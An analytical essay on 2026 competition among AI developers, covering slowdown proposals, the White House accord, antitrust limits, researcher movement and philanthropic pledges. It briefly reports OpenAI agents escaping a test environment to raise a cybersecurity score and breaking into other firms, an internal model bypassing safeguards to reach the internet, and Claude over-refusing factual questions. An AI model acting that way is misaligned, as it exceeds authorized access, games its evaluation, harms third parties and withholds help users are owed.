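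The opposing argument is about trust. Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of finishing first. It thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it wins and a 30% chance if its rival wins, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. A joint slowdown would lower the risk by 5 percentage points whichever company wins, but would give the rival an equal chance of finishing first. The overall risk would then be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%, so the leader should accept the slowdown.

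Now suppose the leader thinks its rival would cause a catastrophe 70% of the time. The same slowdown makes the leader less likely to win, which by its own estimate raises the overall risk from 34% to 35%, so the leader should refuse. If the two companies had started level, the slowdown would not have changed either one's chance of winning, so even this much distrust would not have been a reason to refuse.

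Rivals have their own reason to be suspicious of an agreement to slow down, because even one that treats every company equally can lengthen the leader's lead. If the leader is six months ahead and everyone agrees to work at half speed, the follower will need twelve months to reach the point where the leader is now.

The second half of 2026 is a good test of both arguments because Anthropic led in revenue and developers made more proposals to slow down than ever before.

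### The employees' statement

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research.

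They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the companies want neutral, government-backed checks because no single company can credibly slow down by itself. The US government was already delaying some models, with few published rules. It had suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls and held up part of the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer facing such delays may prefer a predictable rule that also applies to its rivals.

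The statement bound nobody and cost the companies nothing. Individual employees took some risk, and 267 of the 1,134 people on a list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied on the first day had signed anonymously. Support varied a lot between companies, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes:

| Company | Signatures | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
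| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff estimates come from LinkedIn. Google's estimate is the least reliable because it is far below the company's total workforce, but some signatories work outside the AI laboratory.

Anthropic's employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, which fits the idea that people at a leading company feel more able to support a slowdown. But Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI, and they might have signed just as readily if the company had been in third place.

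Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI's interest in pacing therefore seems to come more from its own accident than from Anthropic's lead. Few people from Musk's xAI appear to have signed, and Mowshowitz calls xAI the one conspicuous absence.

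### Amodei's September essay

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for developers to slow down now. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want developers to stop training models.

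His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

These embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could make later agreements between companies easier to enforce. If two companies promise not to start a large training run before March, neither can easily tell from outside whether the other has kept its promise, but an evaluator working inside the other company might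 notice a violation.

The commitment had some drawbacks for Anthropic, because evaluators take up employees' time and see valuable secrets. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but the commitment was voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it. Amodei writes that the evaluators had started work by the end of November.

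OpenAI responded within hours. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", though he had a reason to agree, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

This is the best example in these months of a rival matching a leader's commitment, but both companies were also under pressure from elsewhere. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with his public warning, and members of Congress were angry about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Altman might have promised access that month even if Amodei had not written his essay.

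The essay also drew suspicion, as a leader's proposals tend to. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, said Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power with Anthropic. Such critics can point to Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since the company with the largest commercial advantage has the most to gain from that.

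### The White House accord

On September 29, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed that companies training frontier models should have four layers of control:

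- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. It has no penalties for a company that ignores it and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

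Signing the accord required little of the six companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they already followed several of the recommended practices. Outside audits and board committees could demand more, depending on how much the auditors see and whether a bad report delays a release. An auditor who reviews documents once a year would fit the general idea of an outside audit but learn far less than an evaluator embedded in the company.

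All six signed the same document, so nobody had to wait for a rival to go first. But Trump brought them together, and he did not admire Anthropic, the company in the lead. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", a reference to Trump's political movement. Anthropic's commercial success had not given it much standing with the one person who could bring its rivals together. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

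The accord spread part of Amodei's proposal, since Google, Meta and xAI now formally supported outside evaluation too. But it left out the limits on speed, the part developers found hardest to adopt alone. It also left out Chinese developers and several others, such as Mistral and Amazon.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He said no particular security incident had prompted it.

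Followers seem to be a few months behind Anthropic, and a six-week delay could use up more than a quarter of a five-month lead. But Anthropic may recover some of the time by using more computing power later or by improving other stages of training. Outsiders also can't check whether it would have been ready to begin in November. And better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so some of the work would have been worth doing for business reasons alone.

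OpenAI had already made a similar sacrifice. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI's delay followed a security failure, whereas Anthropic's later one looks more like a leader using its advantage to be cautious. It isn't clear that either company delayed in response to the other.

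Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately helping to build the next, and to give people more time to study it. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in his essay.

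How much research time a waiting period loses depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose it would make researchers 25% faster than the previous model does. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses about three days. A 60-day wait would lose 12 days. If the new model would double researchers' speed, the losses rise to 7 and 30 days. A waiting period therefore sets Anthropic back much more when a runaway acceleration is a real possibility than when AI contributes little to AI research.

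Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research during the wait. That makes sense, but the line between safety and capabilities research will sometimes be unclear. A tool that finds mistakes in training code could make a model safer, more capable or both. Embedded evaluators could help judge such cases. However, Anthropic has called the rule experimental and can drop it.

In the same essay, Amodei proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. He wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have restricted their ability to do so, so a rival could reasonably ask which position the company's lobbyists will support when Congress starts to negotiate.

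### OpenAI's counter-proposals

Later the same day, OpenAI published its own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman call for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Reece thinks the companies differ mainly in that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman focus on how much smarter than people it should be allowed to get.

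A common speed limit would keep the leader in front, but a ceiling would let followers catch up, because the leader has to wait when it reaches the ceiling. Anthropic, which leads in revenue, emphasizes speed, and OpenAI emphasizes a ceiling. Each company may sincerely believe in its proposal, but the proposal would also suit its commercial position. A self-interested motive is less clear if the lead is measured by capability, because the two companies keep overtaking each other.

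OpenAI's ceiling does not require it to give anything up yet, because nobody has agreed on how to measure a model's intelligence relative to people's or where the limit should be. But OpenAI had already made a more concrete sacrifice on November 22, when it published figures on its pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wrote that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures was more important.

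The figures show how well each model predicts text that it has not seen. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the results for 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the examples above do, the probability given to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

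A shared measure like this could help companies agree to limit how fast their models improve. They could, for example, promise that their loss would not fall by more than a certain amount each year. A limit on computing power would be easier to get around, because developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same number of chips. But rivals can't run their models on OpenAI's private code, and developers divide text into tokens differently, so they would first need a common test sample and a common unit of loss. The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining, such as those from training on long tasks.

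Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for publishing the data at "a real cost to itself". He also quotes Kokotajlo, who wrote that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic did. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue when it published first, and Anthropic had not matched it.

OpenAI may have had less to lose by publishing the data, which were good publicity if its progress was better than its reputation after a disappointing launch. Anthropic may also need more than a few days to decide whether to publish the same information, so its silence in early December is weak evidence of distrust. If Anthropic still hasn't published anything comparable by the middle of 2027, the claim that leaders are reluctant to accept their rivals' terms will look stronger.

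### Did Anthropic create the pressure it wants to relieve?

In a December 2026 letter to former colleagues, Zarkesh accused Anthropic of speeding up the race. If he is right, Anthropic is asking its rivals to help solve a problem that its own success made worse. It would also have taught them that the way to influence the industry is to get ahead first and discuss restraint afterwards.

The order of events strengthens his argument. Anthropic built its lead over several years, but took its first steps towards a speed limit only in November 2026, when by its own account AI was already accelerating AI research. The agreement that might justify the acceleration has not been reached.

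The best reply is that the race would have gone on without Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers had their own reasons to automate AI research, which saves money and produces better models. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves little, so a smaller Anthropic might have slowed the others only slightly and had no influence over them. Axios reports that calls for a slowdown once came mainly from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, and gained momentum when senior people at the leading companies joined in. Altman answered Amodei's essay within hours, and he might not have answered a critic who had no frontier model.

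But a company can encourage good practice without being far ahead, as Mowshowitz and Amodei agree. Pachocki's data and OpenAI's part in the employees' statement suggest that the same is true of proposals to slow down. The reply to Zarkesh is therefore a better argument for staying close to the front than for pushing the front forward. A company may not be able to stay close without pushing forward, though, because a developer that aims for second place could easily fall further behind.

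### What competition law allows

After the accord, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports. Sacks holds that they are free to slow down without new rules, which is true of a single company. No law forced Anthropic to start pretraining in November. But a developer might want to slow down only if its rivals do too, and an agreement between them could be illegal.

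Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their benefits. For most others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by Anthropic and OpenAI not to release a better model for six months would look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

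Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers make a similar claim about the race in AI.

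Joint control over the pace of a technology can also make people less safe. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment through an arrangement they had presented as cooperative research. The companies settled without admitting guilt, but the case shows why officials might be suspicious if developers met privately to decide when everyone would introduce a new technology.

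The likely legal position depends on what the companies do together:

| Joint activity | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Asking Congress to impose a speed limit | Generally protected, even if the limit would hurt competitors |
| Research on safety methods and tests | Usually lawful if its benefits outweigh any harm to competition |
| Warning each other about security threats | Usually lawful if they don't share prices or product plans |
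| Agreeing on release dates or maximum capabilities | Risky without legislation or formal government approval |
| Refusing to deal with a developer that won't join | Risky, especially if the group controls something the outsider needs |

A company may also announce its own slowdown and hope that others follow. If they follow independently, the companies have made no agreement. But the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that publicly invited competitors to raise prices with them, so a company is safer saying "we will wait 14 days" than "we will wait if OpenAI does". The law thus discourages the conditional promises that would help most in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting even though both would be better off cooperating.

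The White House accord does not remove the antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Trump's support might make a federal prosecution unlikely for now, but it would not stop states or private companies from suing.

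Developers have several ways to cooperate with less antitrust risk. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter gives some reassurance but does not bind other plaintiffs. Under a law on cooperative research, companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit the damages they would owe if they lost an antitrust suit. The Defense Production Act allows the government to approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a legal defence. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. A law limiting the pace of AI development would be the clearest solution, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other.

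Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, also mentioned antitrust problems, according to Mowshowitz. Agreements about speed do carry antitrust risk, but that risk is a poor excuse for not sharing safety research or test methods.

### Smaller projects that worked

Developers have cooperated more easily when doing so didn't weaken anyone's competitive position. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 generally behaved well. OpenAI found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions when it was unsure, in up to 70% of cases on some tests, while OpenAI's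 reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

Each company learned something from tests it had not designed, and both published the results. However, each chose which models to share, and neither promised to delay a release if the other found a problem. OpenAI was well ahead in revenue at the time, but this lead did not prevent the project. Neither company had to give up much or rely on the other's future behaviour.

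The two companies cooperated again in December 2026 on a more dangerous subject. Their models had helped find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but they did not announce a pause in the statement.

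Each company gives up some scientific credit by keeping these findings private, but neither gains customers by publishing a way to break encryption. Their interests were therefore unusually well aligned, and a government agency was already talking to both. The companies would find it much harder to agree on a speed limit because it would affect the products they sell and the order in which they finish.

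## Where researchers go

Developers compete for researchers as well as customers. Few people have trained the most capable models, and those who have can choose almost any employer. A developer that pulls ahead becomes a more attractive place to work, and it hires partly from rivals, universities and independent institutes. Its success also makes many of its employees rich, and they may later donate some of the money to those institutes.

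### Why researchers join a successful developer

Shares are the most obvious attraction. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and its IPO in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. A researcher who received $1 million of shares in February would have held a little less than $4 million by November, because new shares had diluted the holding. Alphabet was already worth about $4 trillion in June, so a Google employee would make the same gain only if Alphabet grew to about $16 trillion. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former DeepMind staff name the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic as one reason for the departures. They also blame large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race.

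Researchers also want computing power, because more chips let them try more ideas. TMTPost's *谷歌一夜蒸发15000亿，只因失去了两个人*, a Chinese-language article, describes Google teams fighting over chips. It adds that Google sold a large amount of chip capacity to Anthropic in October 2025, so a researcher might conceivably get more use of Google's chips by moving to Anthropic.

Researchers also consider who they will work with and what the company stands for. A well-known recruit can attract former colleagues, and Anthropic's emphasis on safety appeals to some researchers who would hesitate to join another AI company. Anthropic also adds its own shares to those that employees pledge to charity, which gives people who plan to give their wealth away another reason to join.

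### Two departures from Google

On June 18, 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. He had helped invent the design behind nearly all of today's language models. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had left Google before, in 2021, frustrated that it would not release a chatbot. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal in which it paid a reported $2.7 billion to license his startup's technology.

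Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was moving to Anthropic. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed him. The Next Web (2026) describes the four departures as a pattern that clearly benefits Anthropic.

Anthropic's success is a less likely explanation for Shazeer's move, since he joined a company with lower revenue. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also reports departures from several other developers that week. Google had problems too. Kahn thinks science had become less of a priority at DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google presented in May, had missed three release dates by August. That month Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control.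 Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to found a startup, Discovery Loop.

Google's internal problems are hard to separate from its rivals' success. Staff were unhappy partly because Google was behind, and Google was behind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had done well. But Dean's choice shows that unhappy researchers don't have to join a rival. David Silver, another leading DeepMind researcher, also left in 2026 to run his own company, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

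### What the staffing figures show

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives and interns. By its count, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

These percentages describe only people who left, so they don't mean that DeepMind lost a quarter of its researchers. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who departed, though in early 2023 it had hired about 12. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) offers a different measure, the share of recruits who stay for at least two years. Fortune (2025) and Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) report its results, which stand here beside Zeki's:

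| Company | Technical hires per departure (Zeki) | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

The first column exaggerates how much better Anthropic is at keeping people, because a company that grows fast hires many people for each one it loses. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees and lose ten in a year. If one doubles in size and the other grows by a tenth, the first must hire 110 people, or 11 per departure, and the second 20, or two per departure. By Zeki's estimates, technical staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, but only 27% at DeepMind.

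The second column avoids this problem, and DeepMind is almost level with Anthropic in it. But it covers people who joined by about the spring of 2023, when Anthropic was small and its recruits may have been unusually committed. SignalFire (2026), the next edition, gives no new retention rates for individual developers, so it doesn't show whether DeepMind's retention has worsened since the 2025 edition.

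In SignalFire's 2025 data, about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Differences in company size probably explain part of the imbalance. If one company has four times as many engineers as another and 2% of each company's engineers move to the other, four will leave the larger company for each one who leaves the smaller. Anthropic was also creating many new jobs. Still, the difference in size would have to be very large to produce a ratio of 11 to 1 on its own, and Zeki's later figures point the same way.

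Zeki also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and models that handle images or sound, because they made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of recruits. But if DeepMind hires two people for each one who leaves, it gained these specialists overall, hiring about 31 for every 19 it lost. It may still have lost expertise, since a new recruit does not immediately replace someone like Shazeer.

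### Higher pay and travelling know-how

Competition for a few researchers can raise pay for many others. Suppose a company pays 100 researchers $1 million each, and a competitor offers one of them $3 million. Matching the offer costs an extra $2 million a year, but if the other 99 demand the same pay, the extra cost rises to $200 million a year. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match them, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. A company whose shares are rising fast can probably refuse more easily than one whose shares have stopped rising.

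Developers also spend heavily on recruiting. SignalFire found that 9.2% of employees at six leading developers worked in human resources and recruiting, a higher share than at large technology companies. It also found that the best-paid engineers at those large companies now earn at least as much as directors. But it attributes this mainly to AI tools that let one engineer do work that once took several, so competition from AI developers may be only part of the reason.

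Rivals lose knowledge as well as labour. A departing researcher can't legally take a model, but will remember which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. An industry insider quoted by TMTPost says a company can lock its models in a data centre but can't stop the people who built them from taking their intuition elsewhere. Some employers delay this transfer of knowledge with noncompete clauses, which stop a former employee from joining a competitor for a set time. The delay matters most when a lead lasts only a few months.

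If more experienced people join the leader than leave it, its lead should grow. People who leave reduce that lead, and even a few may teach a rival a great deal. A rival can also learn from its other recruits. DeepMind lost ground in language models by Zeki's measure, but gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science.

### How much did the departures cost Alphabet?

Alphabet's shares fell sharply on Monday, June 22, the first trading day after Jumper's announcement. Kahn attributes a fall of more than 5% to the departures of both Jumper and Shazeer. TMTPost also blames both departures, but mentions a fall of over 7% during the day. The Next Web attributes a fall of about 6%, worth more than $245 billion, to Jumper's departure alone. The percentages may differ because the reports used prices from different times, but The Next Web's explanation contradicts the other two.

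On Tuesday, June 23, the day Kahn's article appeared, Fortune also reported that markets had tumbled worldwide because of changed expectations about the US Federal Reserve. If markets fell only on Tuesday, that can't explain Alphabet's loss on Monday. If they had already started falling, the usual event-study calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the loss the market decline might explain. If Alphabet's shares typically move 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, a 1% market fall would account for 1.2 points of a 5% drop. The market would have had to fall by more than 4% to account for all of it.

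Much of the drop was therefore probably specific to Alphabet or to AI companies. The departures could have caused anything from a small part of the drop to nearly all of it, because investors may also have been reacting to Google's delayed models or to reports of unhappy staff that appeared after Jumper's announcement.

If the departures caused most of the $245 billion drop, investors probably took them as a sign that people with inside knowledge had lost confidence in Google, and lowered their expectations for the whole company. The drop was about 90 times the price of the deal that brought Shazeer back, too large to be a sensible estimate of what Jumper was worth to Google. Investors may have misjudged Google's prospects, as they seem to have misjudged Nvidia's after DeepSeek released R1.

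### Do safety researchers gather in one company?

A safety researcher has good reasons to join the leading AI developer. The most capable models are often the most useful to study, and outsiders rarely get full access to them. Anthropic can also offer many colleagues who take the dangers of AI seriously. These colleagues can share tools, check each other's work and publish methods that other developers use.

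Each additional safety researcher probably adds less to a company that already has many. Suppose a careful developer and its rival each have 20 safety researchers, and each researcher has an independent 10% chance of noticing a serious flaw before a release. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, at both companies. If ten researchers then move from the rival to the careful developer, the chance rises 8 percentage points to 96% at the careful developer and falls 23 points to 65% at the rival. The rival's loss would matter less if its managers ignored warnings anyway.

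The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 included two leading members of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. One of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic within weeks. He had already decided that OpenAI was not listening, so although his move fits the idea that Anthropic attracts its rivals' critics, he might have left for a university or a non-profit if Anthropic had not existed.

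A rough count suggests that people with a particular outlook gather at Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 of its employees registered for a San Francisco conference on effective altruism in early 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory together had fewer than half as many. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members worry about AI. Anthropic's staff also signed the July statement on pacing at about three times the rate of OpenAI's.

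Neither count measures how many people do safety research. Someone can attend the conference because they care about malaria, and three of the Anthropic employees who registered were recruiters. Engineers who protect models from theft or test them for dangerous abilities may have no interest in the movement. A better method would be to count each developer's safety researchers every year and record where new ones had worked before, which would show whether Anthropic's safety staff grew by drawing researchers away from its rivals or whether all the developers were hiring more.

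If most safety specialists work at one company, read the same papers and trust the same methods, they may all overlook the same danger. Safety teams at other companies are more likely to notice it if they use different methods and don't depend on Anthropic for their careers.

### Universities and independent institutes

When AI companies recruit only from each other, their combined staff stays the same. Zeki estimates that hiring in the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. If the ten companies' combined technical staff grew at that rate in the latest year, about 3,900 more people joined from outside the group than left it. Those who joined would have included new graduates, engineers from other industries, and people from startups, universities and research institutes. The figure is an upper limit on universities' net loss of researchers to these companies only if staff did grow at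 that rate, and the true loss could be far smaller.

The field can benefit when a researcher joins a company. Jumper was leading DeepMind's AlphaFold team six months after finishing his doctorate, according to TMTPost. He would have struggled to get as much computing power or as many colleagues at a university. DeepMind also made the results freely available to biologists. The paper on AlphaFold2, the version that made the breakthrough, has 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left the company.

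Public research loses more when companies keep their findings to themselves. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish and was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. The delay keeps those papers from competitors as well as the public. A researcher who would have published a method at a university may now keep it private for six months or never publish it. Zeki's analysts think the tighter rules also made DeepMind less attractive to academics, so the secrecy could push some of them towards universities or other companies.

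Independent safety institutes face a similar problem, because the people best qualified to examine AI companies are often the ones those companies want to hire. Karnofsky, for example, co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the first large funders of AI safety research, and worked with METR before he joined Anthropic. His experience may have improved the company's decisions, but he can no longer assess them as an outsider. The recruiters at the San Francisco conference are another sign that Anthropic looks for staff in the same community as these institutes do.

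### Resignations over safety

A few researchers have left developers and publicly criticized them. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safety staff, warning that the "world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". He may have meant competition, though Semafor quotes nothing from him about rivals, or he may have meant deadlines, money or disagreements within the company.

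Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

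Coxon's account is valuable because he had worked for both companies and could compare them. He also gave up a job at a company that was about to sell shares at a record valuation, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating for personal gain. But he saw only some of the decisions made at either company, and his posts don't show that any particular test was shortened because of a rival.

Very few departures lead to public warnings. If 80% of recruits stay for two years, roughly one in ten leaves each year. At Anthropic's estimated size in July 2026, that would be more than 500 people a year. Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh are three of the people who have left. Most of the others may have had no complaint about safety, or may have kept quiet to protect friendships, future jobs or the value of their shares. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they approved, and three resignations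 are weak evidence of general alarm.

Regular exit interviews by someone outside the company would be more informative, especially if they covered everyone who left. They could show whether safety staff leave more often than other researchers, and whether their departures increase after a rival's launch.

### Money that could flow back

Anthropic's success may also pay for research outside the company. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three separate commitments:

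- The company has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of its total in June, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set baseline.
- About half of its employees take part in a donation programme. For each share they pledge, Anthropic adds three if they have been there longer and one if they are newer.
- Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares.

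TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion at a share price of $95, and that Anthropic would add $53 billion. Anthropic would then be adding an average of 2.3 shares for each share pledged, so nearly two thirds of the pledged shares must belong to employees with the more generous match. Other shareholders bear part of the cost. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense.

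The founders' promise is the least certain. Anthropic's stock market filing calls it "voluntary" and "revocable", and the founders have not decided whom to pay or when. Its value has also changed quickly. Transformer put it at about $38 billion in March 2026, and Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, roughly doubled that in October. At the IPO price it was worth $112 billion. If the number of shares stays the same, the commitments are worth:

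| Share price | Founders' pledge | Fund, employees' pledges and company match |
|---|---|---|
| $41.50 (half the IPO price) | $56 billion | $68 billion |
| $83 (IPO price) | $112 billion | $136 billion |
| $87.64 (November 23) | $118 billion | $144 billion |
| About $120 (December 4) | $162 billion | $197 billion |

Even a small share of this money could transform independent safety research. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given about $4 billion to all causes in its history, judging by a comparison in Transformer. Five percent of the employees' pledges and match would be $3.8 billion at a price of $95. That would pay for 760 researchers for ten years if each cost $500,000 a year, including computing power. Institutes could then offer better salaries and lose fewer people to the companies they study. But money can't quickly produce experienced researchers, and if every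 institute tries to hire the same few hundred people, much of the money will go into higher pay.

Much of the money may go to other causes. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, expects some of it to support wild animals and other causes that most donors overlook. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which Karnofsky also co-founded, recommends bed nets and medicine against malaria. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, cites an estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes.

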